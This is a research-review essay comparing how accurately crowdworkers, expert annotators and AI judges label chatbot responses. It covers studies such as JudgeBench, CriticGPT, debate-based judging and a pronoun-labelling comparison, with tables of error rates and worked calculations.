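Annotators may also take confidence as a sign of accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by giving chatbots hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers from Prolific then checked each answer for various errors. The three authors served as the experts and carefully annotated 300 of the answers themselves.

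| Style of answer | Factual errors flagged by crowdworkers | Factual errors flagged by the authors | Largest share crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No style instruction** | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| **Cautious** | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| **Assertive** | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the authors', which assumes that every error the crowdworkers flagged was real. On that generous assumption, they caught about one in eleven factual errors in the assertive answers and more than half in the cautious ones. The authors found fewer errors in the cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers flagged more errors in them than in the assertive ones.

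These rates are rough, with a standard error of around five points, because the authors had about 60 answers per style. They also acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased. Pooling may have hidden some of the errors that crowdworkers noticed. In an earlier experiment, the researchers took the most common of four people's answers, and if they did so again, an error that only one person spotted would have disappeared. Even so, noise is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap on assertive answers.

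Lack of time probably contributed. Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and were paid £0.60 per pair of answers. Their median earnings of more than £13 an hour imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read both answers and check them for seven kinds of error.

More assertive answers also received higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. That doesn't prove that tone raised the marks, because better answers may sound more assertive.

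In the earlier experiment, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, while another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request lowered it much less.

The low weight on factual errors in overall scores may reflect poor detection as much as indifference to facts. The error marks came from crowdworkers, who missed most factual errors in the later experiment. If many of the texts marked error-free contained errors, the estimated penalty for an error would be too small. The people giving overall scores also can't have penalised errors they didn't notice.

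### First impressions

Asking annotators about accuracy, relevance and style separately can produce more careful labels, but this works less well if their general impression of a response influences every rating.

Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the same chatbot had written for a different prompt. A recipe for sloe gin doesn't help someone who asked for a news summary, but the mismatch doesn't make its facts less accurate. The crowdworkers rightly rated these responses lower for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the prompt. The instructions had told them to judge facts in absolute terms.

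In over 97% of cases, crowdworkers rated the misplaced response below the one beside it, so they had noticed what was wrong and inattention doesn't explain their errors. The researchers suspect that people decide early that a response is bad and then expect to find other faults. People could also do the reverse and rate a response as more accurate because its opening is polished. If they do form opinions this way, three separate ratings from one person partly reflect the same opinion.

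The order of the questions also affects the scores. People who had just checked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't.

### Missing rare errors

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it among radiologists and airport baggage screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied it in people labelling images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous.

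In a laboratory experiment, students who knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, as expected when each student is more likely to be wrong than right about a cancerous cell. Leaning towards "healthy" is understandable, since someone who always gave that answer would be right on 90% of the images, but would also miss every cancerous cell.

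The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, which gave users feedback and determined their prizes. When 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to 50% reduced the misses but increased false alarms.

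Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped when feedback was unbalanced. With yes-or-no answers, pooled labels from nine people missed 28% of cancerous cells, and models trained on those labels missed 24%. Probabilities allowed the researchers to correct the crowd's bias with a formula fitted to the feedback images:

ln(corrected odds) = α × ln(original odds) + β

Odds are p/(1 − p). For example, if α and β are both 1, a pooled estimate of 40% becomes 64%, and the label changes from healthy to cancerous. After each person's answers and then the pooled answers were corrected, the labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

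This task used images, and the annotators didn't have to choose between two texts. Still, an annotator who has read thirty accurate responses in a row may well check the next one less closely. But rarity alone probably doesn't explain why crowdworkers missed at least 79% of the factual errors in the chatbot answers. Those errors appeared in 20% of answers without a style instruction, so they were about as common as the cancerous cells in the field experiment. Unlike a cancerous cell, which is at least visible on the screen, a false date looks just like a true one.

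### Careless votes on open platforms

Visitors to a site like Chatbot Arena have even less reason to be careful, because they come to use the chatbots and nobody pays them for a good label. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated careless voting by replacing 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones. Of the three chatbots the paper followed, one rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

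Like random mistakes in training labels, random votes mostly make differences smaller. If a tenth of the votes were random, a chatbot that wins 70% of careful votes would win 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68% overall. Rankings are therefore most likely to change where chatbots are close or have few votes. The three chatbots together appeared in under 10% of the comparisons.

The 10% was an assumption, and Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate the real share. Discarding votes that other people disagree with wouldn't reliably remove the careless ones, because careful people can disagree almost as much. When four computer science students with unlimited time and clear criteria compared answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, their kappas ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

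A person can even disagree with their own earlier vote. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair had a better response, at least one of the two labels would be wrong each time someone's preference changed, so at least 16% of all the labels would be wrong. But many of these choices were matters of taste, so the changes needn't have been mistakes.

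*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena could change which chatbot ranked first. MIT News reported in February 2026 that the researchers examined the votes responsible and found many that seemed to be mistakes, in which the user had chosen a clearly worse answer. They couldn't tell whether those users had misclicked, lost attention or been unsure. The finding doesn't show that mistakes are common on the site, because votes for a weak chatbot over a strong one are the kind that move a ranking most.

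Audits of less selectively chosen votes have reached different conclusions. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the result, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of these, the user preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, though the rectangular pan has almost twice the area. That vote was plainly wrong, but some of the other disagreements may have been about taste.

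*SciArena* (2025), which describes a site where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote on the answers, reviewed 150 votes and judged them reliable. Here too, the reviewers had a stake in what they were assessing. But the voters, as researchers, probably knew enough to spot a bad answer and had a reason to want a good one.

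## How often do AI judges pick the wrong answer when it can be checked?

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to measure how often AI judges get checkable questions wrong. It has 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, both written by GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024. Because a strong model wrote both, the errors tend to be subtle. Of the pairs, 154 are on college exam questions with up to ten options, 98 on reasoning problems such as logic puzzles, 56 on competition mathematics and 42 on programming-contest problems.

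The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so a judge couldn't go by differences in writing style or favour its own answer. But this makes the pairs especially hard for the model that wrote them. The researchers checked this with 270 pairs written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, Claude got 64% of GPT-4o's pairs right but only 45% of its own.

Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders. The judge scores a point if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that always picked the first response would be right on about half the pairs if it saw each pair once, but it would score zero when shown both orders. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once per pair and then stuck with the same response would score 50%.

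### From near chance to 93%

GPT-4o scored 50.9% when it gave only a verdict, and 56.6% when it wrote its own answer before comparing the responses. Tan and colleagues called the lower score no better than random guessing. That is a little harsh, since a judge that guessed afresh each time would have scored about half as much. OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did much better. One of them, o3-mini, scored 70.6% at its lowest effort setting and 80.9% at its highest, where it got all 42 programming pairs right.

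In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same 350 pairs. They counted one verdict per pair, with the responses in random order, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Scoring rule | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o**, verdict only | both orders | 50.9% |
| **GPT-4o**, own answer first | both orders | 56.6% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | both orders | 64.3% |
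| **o3-mini**, high effort | both orders | 80.9% |
| **GPT-4.1** | one order | 71.7% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | one order | 87.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | one order | 88.9% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | one order | 93.1% |

The easier rule makes little difference to GPT-6's score, because swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on only 0.9% of pairs. Even if its first verdict had been right on all of those pairs, its two-order score would still be about 92%. GPT-6 disagreed with the answer key on 24 pairs, and a human reviewer found many of them too unclear to decide. It was right on 98% of programming pairs, 96% of logic puzzles, and about 91% of mathematics and knowledge pairs.

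Some of the JudgeBench questions may have been in GPT-6's training data, because the test has been public since 2024. GPT-6 also did well on PPE, another public test that pairs a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. It scored 88% on 400 PPE pairs covering college exams, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and formatting instructions.

RewardBench 2, a newer test, has the judge pick the best of four responses. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 on 100 of its prompts, 20 each on factuality, staying on the question, mathematics, precise instructions and safety. It picked the preferred response on 75 of them, compared with 25 expected from guessing. With so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 83%. The drop from 93% exaggerates the decline in the judge's accuracy, because there are three wrong responses to reject. A judge that rejects each of them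 91% of the time, independently, picks the best of four 0.91³ ≈ 75% of the time.

### Following a wrong answer

A judge can pick the wrong answer even on a problem it can solve. One MT-Bench question is how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds when x is strictly between −15 and 5, so the integers run from −14 to 4, which makes 19. It is easy to get 20 instead by subtracting −15 from 5, which counts one of the excluded endpoints.

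Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 19 when given only the question. When it had to judge two assistants' answers, it copied one assistant's faulty reasoning and chose 20. A language model bases each word on all the text before it, so a plausible wrong solution in the prompt can cause errors in its own reasoning.

In one test, GPT-4 compared two weak chatbots' answers to ten mathematics questions, judging each pair in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 gradings. That number fell to 6 when it reasoned step by step and to 3 when it was given a reference answer. Ten questions are too few for precise rates, but the fall from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

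The reference answers supplied with MT-Bench came from GPT-4 itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 of the 40 references for mathematics and reasoning questions were incorrect or inconsistent. One question gives the corners of a triangle as (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) and asks for its area. Because of a dropped minus sign, the reference gives an area of 0 and states that there is no triangle. The correct area is 3, so a judge that relied on the reference would have marked the right answer wrong.

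### Judging what it cannot answer

A judge seems unlikely to grade answers well if it can't solve the question itself, and Krumdick and colleagues tested this. They corrected the reference answers to 40 MT-Bench questions and had business and finance experts write 160 new questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. Six models answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses.

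Three analysts with finance degrees then labelled each response correct, incorrect or not sure, using the human-written reference. A response counted as incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear verdict and formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judged the pairs in both orders under three conditions: with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference.

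The table gives the kappa between the analysts' labels and the verdicts of the two strongest judges:

| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o:** questions it could answer | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| **GPT-4o:** questions it couldn't | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B:** questions it could answer | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B:** questions it couldn't | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

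If we ignore ties, a kappa of 0.28 means being right on 64% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.80 means being right on 90%. The questions GPT-4o couldn't answer were presumably harder, but that alone doesn't explain its poor judging, because giving it a correct reference answer nearly eliminated the problem.

A judge's own answer was a good reference only when it was correct. On questions the judges had got wrong, agreement fell for all five judges when they used their own answers as references. Each drop was small compared with its margin of error, but all five would be unlikely to fall by chance. The judges also accepted their own incorrect responses as correct more often than those of other models, and human-written references narrowed that gap.

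These results may slightly overstate the benefit of a human-written reference, because the analysts used the same references to label the responses. If a reference was wrong or too narrow, the judge and the analysts could make the same mistake. Whether a person wrote the reference mattered little, as long as it was correct. On questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and the difference was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

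Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, also found that judges were less accurate on harder questions. Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the largest open models, picked the correct response in 83% of English pairs on college and high-school subjects, but in only 65% of pairs on graduate-level science.

Tan and colleagues compared how well models solve JudgeBench questions with how well they judge pairs of answers to them. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 64.6% and 64.3%. The similarity looks surprising, since a judge is shown the correct answer and only needs to recognise it.

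A simple model roughly accounts for GPT-4o's score of 56.6%. Suppose that GPT-4o tries to solve the question each time it sees the pair, picks the matching response if it succeeds, and guesses at random if it fails. It solves 54.6% of the questions, so in any one order it would be right 54.6% + ½ × 45.4% ≈ 77% of the time. If its attempts are independent, it would be right in both orders 0.77² ≈ 60% of the time, and more often if it reliably solves some questions and reliably fails others. Its actual score was slightly lower, and the other three models that Tan and colleagues compared in this way also scored two to five points below the same calculation. One likely reason is that a judge that fails to solve the question may reach the same wrong answer as the incorrect response and pick that one, rather than guess at random.

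The link between solving and judging was weaker within subjects. On mathematics, GPT-4o judged 75% of the pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the questions, perhaps because spotting a false step is easier than finding a full solution. On programming, it solved 74% of the questions but judged only 60% of the pairs correctly. A bug may appear only on unusual inputs, and the judge had to find it by reading the code.

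### Errors the judge doesn't notice

In JudgeBench, the judge has to choose between two different answers, which in effect reveals that there is an error to find. A judge that grades one response at a time doesn't get that hint. Son and colleagues took well-rated answers to questions about Korean culture and had an annotator plant false information in them. They kept 54 altered answers in which all three reviewers agreed that the planted claim was false, and discarded 34 others.

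GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded each altered answer and wrote feedback, which the researchers read to see whether the judge had noticed the error. Each model caught only 9 of the 54:

| Size of the change | Number of answers | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A word or so** | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| **A sentence** | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| **A paragraph** | 7 | 4 | 6 |

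The judges did better when they saw the altered answer next to the original. GPT-4o chose the original in 67% of the pairs and Claude in 69%. GPT-4o named the real error 26 times and Claude 32 times, roughly three times as often as before. The two texts were almost identical, so comparing them helped the judges locate the error, but comparison rarely helps that much with real pairs.

Some of the correct choices were also lucky. GPT-4o chose the original 36 times, but in at least 10 of those cases it hadn't identified the error. It gave a made-up reason for preferring one answer in 13 pairs, and Claude did so in 16. Two reward models did no better than guessing.

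The Korean test doesn't show whether the judges lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. A simpler problem is that many judges approve nearly everything. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes a 2025 study that used 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same fourteen judged whether the feedback was valid. They approved over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it also approved the least valid feedback, at 83.8%.

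Overall accuracy can hide a judge's failure to catch invalid feedback. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge that approves 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 89% of the time. A judge that approves everything would be right 90% of the time.

Such a judge is also bad at telling a good model from a mediocre one. When 90% of a model's feedback is valid, the judge approves about 94% of it. When only 70% is valid, the judge still approves about 90%. A 20-point difference in quality shrinks to about 4 points. If the team knows the judge's two approval rates, it can undo the shrinkage:

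share valid = (approval rate − rate for invalid feedback) / (rate for valid feedback − rate for invalid feedback)

For the mediocre model, this gives (0.897 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 70%. The correction requires human labels to measure the two rates, and it estimates only the overall share of valid feedback, not which pieces are invalid.

AICET used a more elaborate version of this idea. Its largest error in estimating a model's quality was 1.2% when it had human labels for feedback from five models, which took about 200 hours of work. A majority vote of the fourteen judges was off by up to 14.8%, because the judges that tended to approve feedback outvoted the few that objected. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected cut the largest error to 2.8%.

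The same habit would make preference labels less accurate. If a judge assessed each response separately and accepted 75% of incorrect ones and rejected 4% of correct ones, it would choose the incorrect response in (0.75 + 0.04)/2 ≈ 40% of pairs, by the formula given earlier for human evaluators.

### What newer models still miss

AI judges have improved most since 2024 on problems that take several steps to solve, but a team benefits only if it uses a model that reasons through them. Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict and writes no text. Both scored 92.5% on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, an older test that mixes chat, safety and reasoning. On JudgeBench's logic puzzles, GPT-6 scored 96% and JEV 68%. JEV was about as good as GPT-6 when a judge could tell which response was better from the text alone, and much worse when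 the judge had to derive or check a result.

JEV costs about four cents per thousand judgements, compared with about $12 for GPT-6. GPT-4.1 mini, another cheap judge, scored 64% on JudgeBench. One way to reduce cost without losing accuracy is to send only the doubtful cases to the expensive model. Li and colleagues kept JEV's verdict if its confidence was high enough and otherwise used GPT-6's. This combination matched GPT-6's accuracy on 570 new pairs, but it saved only about a quarter of the cost because JEV's confidence was too low on 74% of the pairs.

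GPT-6's 93% on JudgeBench is also weak evidence of how well it judges answers to questions at the limit of its own ability. The pairs were difficult in 2024 because GPT-4o kept getting the questions wrong, and GPT-6 can solve far more of them. A new test built from GPT-6's own inconsistent answers would probably be harder for it, as Claude's pairs were for Claude. Developers who use a model to judge its successor have a similar problem, because the successor will answer some questions that the judge can't solve.

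Programming remains harder to judge than mathematics on at least one test. On RM-Bench, which pairs answers that may differ by a single subtle error, GPT-6 picked the right answer in 96% of mathematics comparisons but 89% of programming comparisons. Elaborate writing in the wrong answer misled JEV badly but lowered GPT-6's overall accuracy by less than two points.

The tendency to approve wrong answers is harder to track over time, because the newer results come from different tasks. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 a question, a passage of evidence and an answer that was either correct or invented. According to the supplied labels, it accepted 97% of the correct answers but rejected only 80% of the invented ones. Much of that gap may come from wrong labels, since a human recheck of a small sample found that the evidence supported most of the answers labelled invented that GPT-6 had accepted.

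Newer judges did far worse without evidence to check against. Li and colleagues gave them 200 longer chatbot responses, half of which people had labelled as containing false statements and half as free of them. GPT-5.4 matched 56% of the labels, GPT-4.1 mini 54% and JEV 53.5%, when guessing would match 50%. Some of these labels may be wrong too. But GPT-5.4's average confidence in its verdicts was 96%. JEV's was 91%, and was no higher when it agreed with the label than when it didn't.

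## Who is more accurate when people and AI judges face the same checkable questions?

To compare people and models fairly, researchers need to give them the same items, information, tools and instructions, and score them against the same answers. GPT-6's high score on JudgeBench and the high error rates of Wen and colleagues' readers don't show that the model is the better judge, because the readers had different questions and very little time. The studies that come closest to a fair comparison cover bugs in code, questions about short stories and the meaning of a pronoun, and their results don't all favour the same side.

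### Finding bugs in code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's contractors with two models at reviewing short pieces of Python code. The models were ChatGPT, prompted to write a critique, and CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques.

The team paid contractors to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, so that the bugs' locations would be known. For example, a function that should create several separate lists might instead create one list under several names, so a change made under one name would appear under all of them. The contractor described the bug in writing and was supposed to check that a model critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors and the two models then reviewed the altered code. Contractors graded each critique on whether it had pointed out the planted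 bug. They could see the bug's description but not who or what had written the critique, and nobody graded their own.

The reviewers came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them.

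Both models caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper plots the catch rates but doesn't give the percentages. It reports that graders preferred the models' critiques of this code to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

Most of the conditions favoured the human contractors. They had plenty of time and could run the code, while the models could only read it, and the bugs were mostly ones that a model had missed at least once. CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on planted bugs of the same kind, but ChatGPT was not and still beat the contractors. McAleese and colleagues accept that some programmers could surely outperform the models, and limit their claim to the experienced contractors OpenAI used.

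"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" gives three reasons why the contractors did poorly. The most important is that they wrote shorter reviews. They also sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The difference in review length complicates the result, because a reviewer who lists ten possible problems is more likely to include the real one than a reviewer who lists two. The models also complained about trivial matters and reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT.

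False alarms matter for preference labels, since an imaginary bug in the correct program can make a judge choose the faulty one. Suppose a contractor catches 40% of faulty programs and rejects 5% of correct ones, while a model catches 80% and rejects 45% (these numbers are invented). If each judges the two programs in a pair separately, the formula from the discussion of human errors gives:

- contractor chooses the faulty program: (0.60 + 0.05)/2 = 32.5%
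- model chooses the faulty program: (0.20 + 0.45)/2 = 32.5%

The model catches twice as many bugs, but its preference labels are no better. The real models may have done better or worse than this, but we can't tell from their catch rates alone.

The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's critiques and let them delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and added them less often. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer imaginary bugs, though still more than the critiques people wrote alone.

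On a second set of programs, with natural errors that a contractor had already noticed during ordinary labelling, graders preferred critiques by a person and CriticGPT together to unaided human ones 60% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the human ones 63% of the time, and the gap between the two rates is within the margin of error. The person's help therefore reduced false alarms without clearly making the critiques more useful. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also reports that the model's imaginary bugs sometimes led people to make labelling mistakes.

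### Choosing between two programs

McAleese and colleagues also ran an experiment much closer to preference labelling. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult contest-style programming problems many times, then paired solutions that passed all the tests with solutions that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution in each pair, this time without running the code.

The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. Showing them a critique of each solution, written by an early version of the critic, made no significant difference. The critic couldn't find the bugs on these problems either. The researchers suspect this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw.

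We can't tell from the experiment whether people or models were more accurate, because the paper gives no score for a model choosing between the same solutions. But the results suggest that the models' lead on planted bugs may not extend to the mistakes a strong model makes on problems at the limit of its ability. Reasoning models have since done much better on JudgeBench's programming pairs, though on different problems.

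CriticGPT is now out of date. OpenAI later built a code reviewer that can run programs and search a whole project. It described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. With the newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5, and a smaller share of its comments were false alarms. A current model would therefore probably beat the 2024 contractors by more than CriticGPT did.

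### Judging arguments about an unread story

Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they hadn't read, relying on AI systems that had read it. In a debate, two systems argued for opposite answers. In a "consultancy", one system argued for an answer the researchers assigned, and that answer was wrong half the time. The systems could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

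The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform that finds workers by referral. After training, they kept 21 based on how well the workers agreed with each other and explained their answers. These 21 then had five weeks of practice rounds before the final test of 47 questions, which is far more preparation than most crowdworkers get.

The best AI judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time:

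| What the judge had to go on | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| **Question and answers only** | 60% | 48% |
| **Consultancy** | 78% | 54% |
| **Debate** | 88% | 76% |
| **The whole story** | 89% | 92.5% |

The two middle rows are the fair comparisons, because people and the model judged arguments about the same questions. The 12-point lead in debates is about six questions out of 47, so its exact size is uncertain. In the first row, people answered a separate set of 24 questions, too few to show that they could beat chance.

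The debate figures also limit how often the model can have been right when it disagreed with a person. People were wrong 12% of the time, so the model alone was right at most 12% of the time. Because people were 12 points more accurate overall, at that maximum a person alone would have been right 24% of the time. The model was therefore right in at most 12 of every 36 disagreements, or one third. If the model and people were both wrong on some questions, that share was lower.

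In consultancy, GPT-4 Turbo was right 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% it would have scored by always believing the consultant. People were misled less often. In about three quarters of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed the false answer. In 14%, they had believed the consultant without plausible evidence.

The model probably did poorly partly because persuasive writing swayed it. It preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified despite instructions to ignore them. GPT-4 Turbo became much more accurate when the researchers gave it only the quotations, without the arguments. Of the 16 people who filled in a feedback form, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

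People also had a better sense of when they might be wrong. In debates without further questions from the judge, human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions and were 94% accurate. GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident. Its confidence sometimes stayed above 98% even when swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict.

Combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy more than asking the model repeatedly. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Taking the majority vote of repeated GPT-4 Turbo judgments added only about four points, on a larger set of questions. A model is more likely to repeat its own mistakes than different people are to make the same ones. People didn't always read the same version of a debate, though, which may explain some of their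 gain.

A panel of people was therefore a better judge than GPT-4 Turbo when neither could see the evidence. We can't tell whether that holds for today's models or other subjects. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the debates to mathematics, programming and science, but used weaker language models as judges instead of people. They left the comparison with people to future work.

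### Answering with the story in hand

Judges giving preference labels can usually read the story. When GPT-4 Turbo could read the whole story, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, slightly above the 89% for people. But the 89% was taken from the researchers who created the questions, and the comparison isn't fair.

Their readers chose among four answers, while the model chose between two. The 89% also covers a broader set of difficult questions. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly, so the original readers scored 100% on them by definition. That score isn't a fair benchmark either, because a new group of readers would make some mistakes.

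The selection also required that fewer than half of the readers given only 45 seconds with the story answered correctly. Human accuracy on these questions could therefore be perfect or below 50%, depending on how long people had to read. GPT-4 Turbo's 92.5% falls between the two, which suggests that when the evidence is long but available, a model is a much better judge than a person in a hurry but may not beat a careful one.

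### Applying a written definition

In the newest comparison, *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the linguist Carlos Hartmann asked ordinary crowdworkers and recent models to decide what "they" meant in 174 Reddit comments. The word could refer to several people, to anyone of a certain kind (as in "a driver who loses their keys") or to one particular person, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

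The people and the models read the same 250-word explanation of the categories. Each person then labelled 48 comments in about an hour, while the models labelled all 174. The people and some of the models could open the original Reddit discussion. Only the people got ten practice examples. The crowdworkers came from Prolific and earned £15 an hour, which is high for that site. The local students, whom Hartmann chose for their strong results in linguistics classes, received 30 Swiss francs each.

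| Labeller | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **25 crowdworkers** without claimed expertise | 69.0% |
| **41 crowdworkers** claiming expertise in English | 68.5% |
| **7 local students** | 80.8% |
| **Most common answer** from the students and self-described experts | 86.2% |
| **Kimi K3**, an open-source model, with web search | 94.5% |
| **Best individual**, one of the students | 95.7% |

The crowdworkers' claimed expertise made no difference. Hartmann suspects that "English language", the skill they had listed on Prolific, meant different things to different people. The students did better, but with only seven of them, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many of the crowdworkers seem to have been inattentive, and Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 self-described experts when selecting the more reliable annotators. The remaining group averaged only 78.5%, even though they were selected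 partly for their high scores on this same test.

Kimi K3's score was the highest among more than 40 combinations of model and prompting method, and picking the highest of so many scores slightly exaggerates its accuracy. But six other combinations also scored above 90%, so the models' advantage over a typical person wasn't luck.

On the comments that the best student labelled, the student scored 95.7% and the most accurate model scored 89.9%. That gap is only about three comments, so it may disappear on a larger set.

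We can also estimate who would be right when Kimi K3 and a person disagree, assuming that the different groups' comments were about equally difficult. Kimi K3 was wrong on 5.5% of comments, so only the person was right on at most 5.5%. When exactly one of the two was right, Kimi K3 would be the one at least 78% of the time against a typical student and at least 85% against a typical crowdworker. With three categories to choose from, both would be wrong in some disagreements.

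Some of the human errors came from a reasonable reading of the words rather than carelessness. The instructions classed words like "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people treated them as referring to anyone of a certain kind. The models mostly followed the instructions. Hartmann plans to revise the categories as a result and sees the people's resistance as useful. But accepting the alternative label on the three comments concerned would raise the selected group's average by only about one point, so these errors explain little of the gap.

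The models' lead also depends on which comments a study includes. Hartmann balanced the three categories, but in ordinary writing "they" usually refers to several people, and the best model made no mistakes on those cases. With the categories in their natural proportions, these easy cases would be more common, and the best model's estimated accuracy would be 98.6%, compared with 92.3% for the selected group of people. The gap would shrink from 16 points to about 6. The best model was weakest where "they" meant one particular person, and on those cases it was about as accurate as the selected group.

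On comments that Hartmann thought were unclear without the rest of the discussion, GPT-5 was less accurate when it could look up the discussion than when it couldn't. When it wasn't warned to be cautious, it opened the discussion for 106 comments, but Hartmann thought only 28 of them needed it. It was right on 84% of those 106 comments and 94% of the rest, although the ones it chose to look up the discussion for may have been harder.

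### The comparison that would settle it

The most direct test of preference labels would be to have ordinary crowdworkers and current AI judges label the same pairs of chatbot responses, then check both sets of labels against an answer key. None of these studies did that. In the pronoun study, judges labeled one comment at a time, and in the code study they mostly wrote critiques. In the reading study, judges chose between two answers, but the people were highly trained and the model is now old.

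Such a test could be small and use JudgeBench's 350 pairs. If one crowdworker labelled each pair and disagreed with the AI judge on 30% of them, the standard error of the accuracy gap would be about three points, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one between Kimi K3 and the students. The researchers would have to decide how much time to give the crowdworkers and whether to let them run code or search the web. They should also include people with relevant training, since a model can beat hurried crowdworkers and still be less accurate than someone who knows the subject.

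## What if the answer key is wrong?

Checking both sets of labels against JudgeBench's key would show which set is more accurate only if the key is reliable. A reference answer may contain a mistake, a software test may reject a correct program or pass a faulty one, and the key may credit a response that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. A correct judgment that conflicts with a faulty key is then counted as an error.

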